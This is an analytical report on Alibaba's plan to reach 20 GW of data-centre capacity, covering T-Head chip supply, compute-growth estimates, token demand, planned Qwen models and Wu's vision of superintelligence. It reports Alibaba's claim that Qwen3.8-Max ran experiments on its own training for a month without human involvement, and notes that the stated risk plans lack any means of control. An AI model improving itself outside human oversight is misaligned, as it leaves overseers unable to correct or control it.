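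The 20 GW target would require far more chips than T-Head has made so far. Alibaba Cloud would have to add about 14.5 GW to its present 5 or 6 GW. If half of this went to AI chips that each use 2 kilowatts, including a share of the server and the cooling, Alibaba would need about 3.6 million chips over six years. That is 600,000 a year, more than T-Head's total shipments up to April 2026. Alibaba would need even more chips if each used less power.

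T-Head's revenue also suggests that it is starting from a small base. A Caixin headline from 11 November put it at a scale of RMB 10 billion a year, about 5% of Alibaba's annual capital expenditure at the September quarter's rate. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese phrase could also mean a few tens of billions, and capital expenditure also pays for buildings and other equipment. Even so, T-Head would have to grow to several times its size to become Alibaba's main chip supplier.

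T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, designs chips but does not manufacture them, so its growth depends on companies that Alibaba does not control. US rules limit both the equipment that Chinese chip factories can buy and China's imports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Using Chinese chips therefore does not fully free Alibaba from US controls. Constructing data centres is less of a problem, at least by Alibaba's account. 李 reports that the company can now deliver a large AI data centre in 100 days.

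Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals, was gloomier about the new rule. Its president, Martin Lau, said the day before Alibaba's call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. But he expected no problem with inference, and chief strategy officer James Mitchell told analysts that the cloud business mainly runs inference and so would not suffer. He said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips was enough for that work.

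Wu was more confident, telling analysts that Alibaba's progress on Chinese computing was "already ahead of our original expectations". But he lowered his forecast for cloud growth, while Tencent reported no effect on its cloud business. One likely reason for the difference is that Alibaba sells more capacity for training than Tencent does. Wu listed training by AI labs as a source of demand for Alibaba's cloud, and Chinese companies have depended on foreign chips most for training.

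Alibaba and Tencent both now need more Chinese chips. Tencent's capital expenditure in the September quarter rose 527% to RMB 81.4 billion, Ganglani reports, well above Alibaba's RMB 50.5 billion. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. Alibaba has an advantage because it owns a chip designer, T-Head, but T-Head will have to compete with other Chinese designers for factories and memory.

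## What the forecasts imply for the scaling of AI

In his September 2025 keynote, Wu presented Alibaba's data centres as preparation for artificial superintelligence (ASI). He described three stages to ASI, according to Geopolitechs. In the first, models learned from human writing. In the second, which Wu thought had begun, AI agents use software tools and write code to do tasks that people set. In the third, models take in raw data from the physical world and improve their own training until they surpass humans.

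Each stage needs more compute than the one before. A chatbot uses compute only when someone asks it a question, but an agent can work all day. Wu expects each person to have dozens or even hundreds of agents, and suggests everyone may one day rely on the equivalent of 100 GPUs. In the third stage, every interaction would also adjust the model's parameters, so training would never stop.

Wu concludes that only clouds with millions of processors can meet this demand, and that the world may have just five or six of them. He calls Alibaba's spending "saturation investment", a Chinese business expression for investing more in a goal than it seems to require, so that a lack of money doesn't hold it back. If the market will have room for so few companies, building too little is a worse mistake than building too much.

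This explains why Alibaba would want to be large, but not how large. Wu gave no estimate of the compute that ASI would need, and adding servers does not by itself supply the raw data and better learning methods that his third stage depends on. When he explained a tenfold build-out to analysts in May 2026, he worked backwards from a revenue target. He also said at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that ASI "remains far in the future", according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

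### From energy to compute

A data centre's compute is the product of four factors:

compute = power × share reaching AI chips × computation per unit of energy × utilisation

Utilisation here means the fraction of peak speed that chips reach on real work. A chip that is always running a job can still have low utilisation if it spends much of its time waiting for data.

A Stanford report covered by Business Today (2026) found that AI data centres worldwide drew about 29.6 GW in late 2025, of which 11.8 GW, or 40%, reached the AI chips. At that ratio, 20 GW of data centres running only AI would deliver 8 GW to their chips, enough for about 11 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, and the stock has since grown. Since 11 million H100s would give 100 each to only about 110,000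 people, Wu's vision of personal computing power depends on far better chips as well as more data centres.

The same formula also gives the growth in compute. In Wu's 2025 forecast, energy use grows tenfold between 2022 and 2032. The computation that leading AI chips perform per unit of energy has risen by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, it would grow about 29-fold in ten years. If the other two factors stay the same, compute would grow about 290-fold over the same period, or 76% a year.

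The result is sensitive to the efficiency trend:

| Yearly gain in computation per unit of energy | Gain over ten years | Growth in compute with tenfold energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 10× |
| 20% | 6× | 62× |
| 33% | 18× | 180× |
| 40% | 29× | 290× |

The 33% row may be more realistic than the 40% row. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so efficiency improved by roughly 33% a year. The 40% trend describes the best new chips, and a company's average efficiency can improve more slowly because it keeps older chips running.

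The largest uncertainty is the share of power that reaches AI chips. In 2022 Alibaba Cloud mostly ran ordinary servers, and AI has taken a growing part of its electricity since then. If AI chips used 5% of the total in 2022 and use 30% in 2032, AI compute would grow by a factor of about 1,700 instead of 290.

Utilisation can rise too, sometimes quickly. 李 (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that, according to Alibaba, its model Qwen3.8-Max rewrote the software for running a smaller model on a new T-Head chip and raised throughput by 96%. That gain equals about two years of progress in chip efficiency, but a company cannot repeat it indefinitely because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

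Wu's forecasts imply that AI will keep scaling, but more slowly than it has in recent years, even on the higher estimate. Growth of 1,700 times in a decade is about 2.1 times a year, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Tenfold growth in energy use over the decade is only 26% a year, while the power needed to train the most advanced models has been doubling annually, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

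### The effect of Chinese chips

Less efficient chips would lower the growth in compute because they do less computation per gigawatt. If Alibaba's chips in 2032 were half as efficient as the best available, or about two years behind if efficiency improves 40% a year, the 290-fold growth would fall to 145-fold. If such chips supplied only half of its compute, growth would be about 190-fold. 钛媒体 reports that Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2026 that T-Head supplied about 10% of Alibaba Cloud's computing power and had a medium-term goal of 50%. Wu has since said that T-Head will provide the vast majority of new AI chips after 2027.

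Slower improvement in energy efficiency would reduce compute growth more than a fixed efficiency gap would. The US limits on chipmaking equipment make slower improvement more likely, since finer manufacturing processes are a major source of energy savings. If efficiency rose by only 20% a year, compute would grow 62-fold.

Alibaba's Hebei data centre draws five kilowatts or more per H100 equivalent of output, which gives an idea of how much extra power slow chips need. The worldwide average is about two kilowatts, based on the 29.6 GW that AI data centres drew and the 15 million H100 equivalents. However, the Hebei chips are probably Nvidia's, so this figure doesn't show how efficient T-Head's chips are. Alibaba has not published the power draw of T-Head's V900, so the chip's threefold gain in performance could come from better efficiency, higher power use or both.

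### Tokens and machine thinking

Wu also said in 2025 that token consumption was doubling every two to three months, which is a 16- to 64-fold increase per year. To sustain that with compute growing 76% a year, the computation needed per token would have to fall by a factor of 9 to 36 every year.

The claim was a plausible description of growth at the time. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* reports that daily model calls on Alibaba's platform had risen 15-fold in a year, which corresponds to a doubling about every three months. For China as a whole, 钛媒体 gives official figures of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and a Huawei executive's figure of about 500 trillion in September. If the two counts are comparable, national consumption grew almost as fast, doubling in a little over three months.

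Such growth is possible from a small base, as long as companies can move servers over from other work and make each token much cheaper. Better software can greatly lower the cost of a token. 赵's *阿里云WAIC论坛* reports that at an Alibaba Cloud forum in 2026, Mark Collier of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used AI programming tool, described improvements to DeepSeek's software that nearly tripled throughput on the same hardware. Epoch AI found that the price of a token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Even if the whole fall came from savings in computation and continued at the same rate, it would allow token use to grow only about sixfold a year.

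Even sixteenfold annual growth would multiply token use by about 270 million over seven years. Wu was describing current demand and did not predict this increase, so the figure cannot serve as a forecast for 2032.

Wu gave a much larger number in his 2026 keynote. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a reprint of Alibaba's press release, quotes him as saying that machine thinking is less than 3% of all human thinking and might "eventually" reach 1,000 times human capacity. That would be growth of at least 33,000 times. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* gives the 3% as a share of *total* thinking, human and machine, which would make the growth about 32,000 times. The Chinese wording that 李 quotes supports the press release. Wu also predicts that machines will do 99.9% of cognitive work, which is the same 1,000-to-1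 ratio, since 1,000 out of 1,001 is 99.9%.

If energy use grew tenfold, efficiency would have to supply the remaining 3,300-fold increase. If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips alone would take 24 years to achieve that. Over ten years, they would provide a 29-fold gain, and models would have to do about 115 times as much thinking per calculation to make up the rest. The fall in token prices makes such a gain conceivable, but there is no agreed unit of thinking for measuring it.

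Wu offered electricity as a precedent, saying that the world's output for a year around 1900 would last only two hours today. That is growth of about 4,400 times over more than a century. He gave no date for the 1,000-fold growth in machine thinking, and the press release introduces it with "if". Anyone with access to Alibaba's meters could check in 2032 whether its energy use had grown tenfold, but no comparable test exists for machine thinking. The 1,000-fold figure is better understood as an argument that the market is far from its limit.

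### Larger models

Alibaba's most concrete plan for using the extra compute is a series of larger models. Wu announced models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters and, according to 澎湃新闻, described them as a step towards ASI. The press release gives these sizes for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5; Qwen 4 is already in training.

The new models would have roughly two and a half to five times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token times the number of tokens in its training data. If both grew in step with total size, training would take about 6 to 25 times as much compute. If Alibaba's compute grew 76% a year, it would take three to six years to increase that much. Releasing the models sooner would require Alibaba to use a larger share of its chips, add less data or train more efficiently.

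A 10-trillion-parameter model might need much less compute than its size suggests, because Alibaba has been working on efficiency. Its Qwen3-Next model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, according to KrASIA, and 李 reports that the architecture planned for the next generation cuts training costs by nearly 90%. At one byte per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model's parameters alone would still fill the memory of 47 V900 chips.

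Alibaba is also using compute to automate research. It says Qwen3.8-Max ran experiments on its own training for more than a month, completing 33 cycles without human involvement. It also says the model's score on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. This resembles the self-improvement in Wu's third stage, although Alibaba credits part of the gain to other training techniques. In 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), 瞿骜 (Qu Ao), a former member of ByteDance's AI research team, calls recursive self-improvement in general a gimmick for now and says that only parts of the loop work.

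### Rivals' capacity

Alibaba's target of 20 GW is about two-thirds of the power that all the world's AI data centres drew in late 2025, but its American rivals are also growing. The 38 GW reported for Microsoft by 2032 is nearly twice as large, though that figure comes from the press, whereas Wu announced Alibaba's target himself. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for at least 10 GW of AI data centres (zhangxinyue, 2025). All of that capacity is for AI, while Alibaba's 20 GW also has to run databases, websites and other ordinary cloud services.

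Comparing gigawatts may also understate the American lead. If Microsoft's chips were twice as efficient as Alibaba's, its 38 GW would provide nearly four times the compute of Alibaba's 20 GW, given the same mix of work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Among Chinese companies, spending is easier to compare than power, and Tencent's capital expenditure exceeded Alibaba's in the September 2026 quarter.

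### Belief in ASI, a sales case or a supply problem

Some observers saw the 2025 speech by Wu, who rarely spoke in public, as a change in how Chinese technology companies think about AI. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. She writes that Chinese executives usually treat AI as a practical tool, and that many avoided presenting grand visions in public after the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021.

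The newsletter ChinaTalk republished her essay with a more doubtful introduction. Its editor thought Wu sounded sincere but that the stock market probably explained more of the change in tone. KrASIA reports that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% during the day of the speech, to their highest level since 2021. Alibaba also promised more spending and announced a partnership with Nvidia that day, so the rise does not show that investors cared about ASI. KrASIA adds that the roadmap resembled Google DeepMind's earlier scale of AI capabilities.

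Afra's own reporting also suggests that one speech can only partly represent an industry. During five weeks in China that summer, she found that AI startup founders were still looking to Silicon Valley for the next breakthrough. Wu's emphasis varied with the occasion too. He said at his own company's conference that the path to ASI was becoming clearer, but six weeks later in Wuzhen he said ASI was far in the future and endorsed the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy by 2035.

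Banks' use of the 20 GW target shows how the forecasts can serve as a sales pitch. Citi translated the target into about $160 billion of external cloud revenue in the 2033 fiscal year, and UBS into about $170 billion in 2032, according to 钛媒体. But Alibaba has also spent about RMB 240 billion since April 2025. That spending is good evidence that it expects to sell much more AI computing, but weak evidence that it expects ASI, because the same data centres would pay off if customers used many more ordinary agents.

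The possible cut to the target in November 2026 instead supports the view that access to chips determines how fast a company can scale, whatever its executives believe. The cut could affect AI development more than the change in gigawatts suggests. If Alibaba reached 16 GW instead of 20, with chips half as efficient as planned, it would have only 40% of the planned compute.

### What Wu said about risk

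Near the end of the 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future", and gave examples of people and AI working together. He said that once AI could improve itself, humanity would "press the 'accelerator'", but he did not discuss how people would keep control of such a system or what should happen if it went wrong. In Wuzhen, he included a "secure" future in a closing list of goals but did not say what security would require.

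The 2026 keynote was similarly hopeful. Yicai Global reports that Wu ended by saying that more powerful AI makes humans more powerful. He also said that AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values. In 李's account, this remark came in a passage about models that understand sound, images and expressions, not one about controlling superintelligence.

In his public case for 20 GW, Wu treats chips, construction and the supply chain as the limits on growth, and makes no allowance for a developer choosing to slow down. Yet in the days before the speech, Anthropic and OpenAI had signalled that they would slow the development of their most advanced AI because of safety concerns, including about self-improvement, and technology shares fell, according to 凤凰网. Alibaba then presented Qwen3.8-Max's month of unsupervised self-improvement as an achievement.
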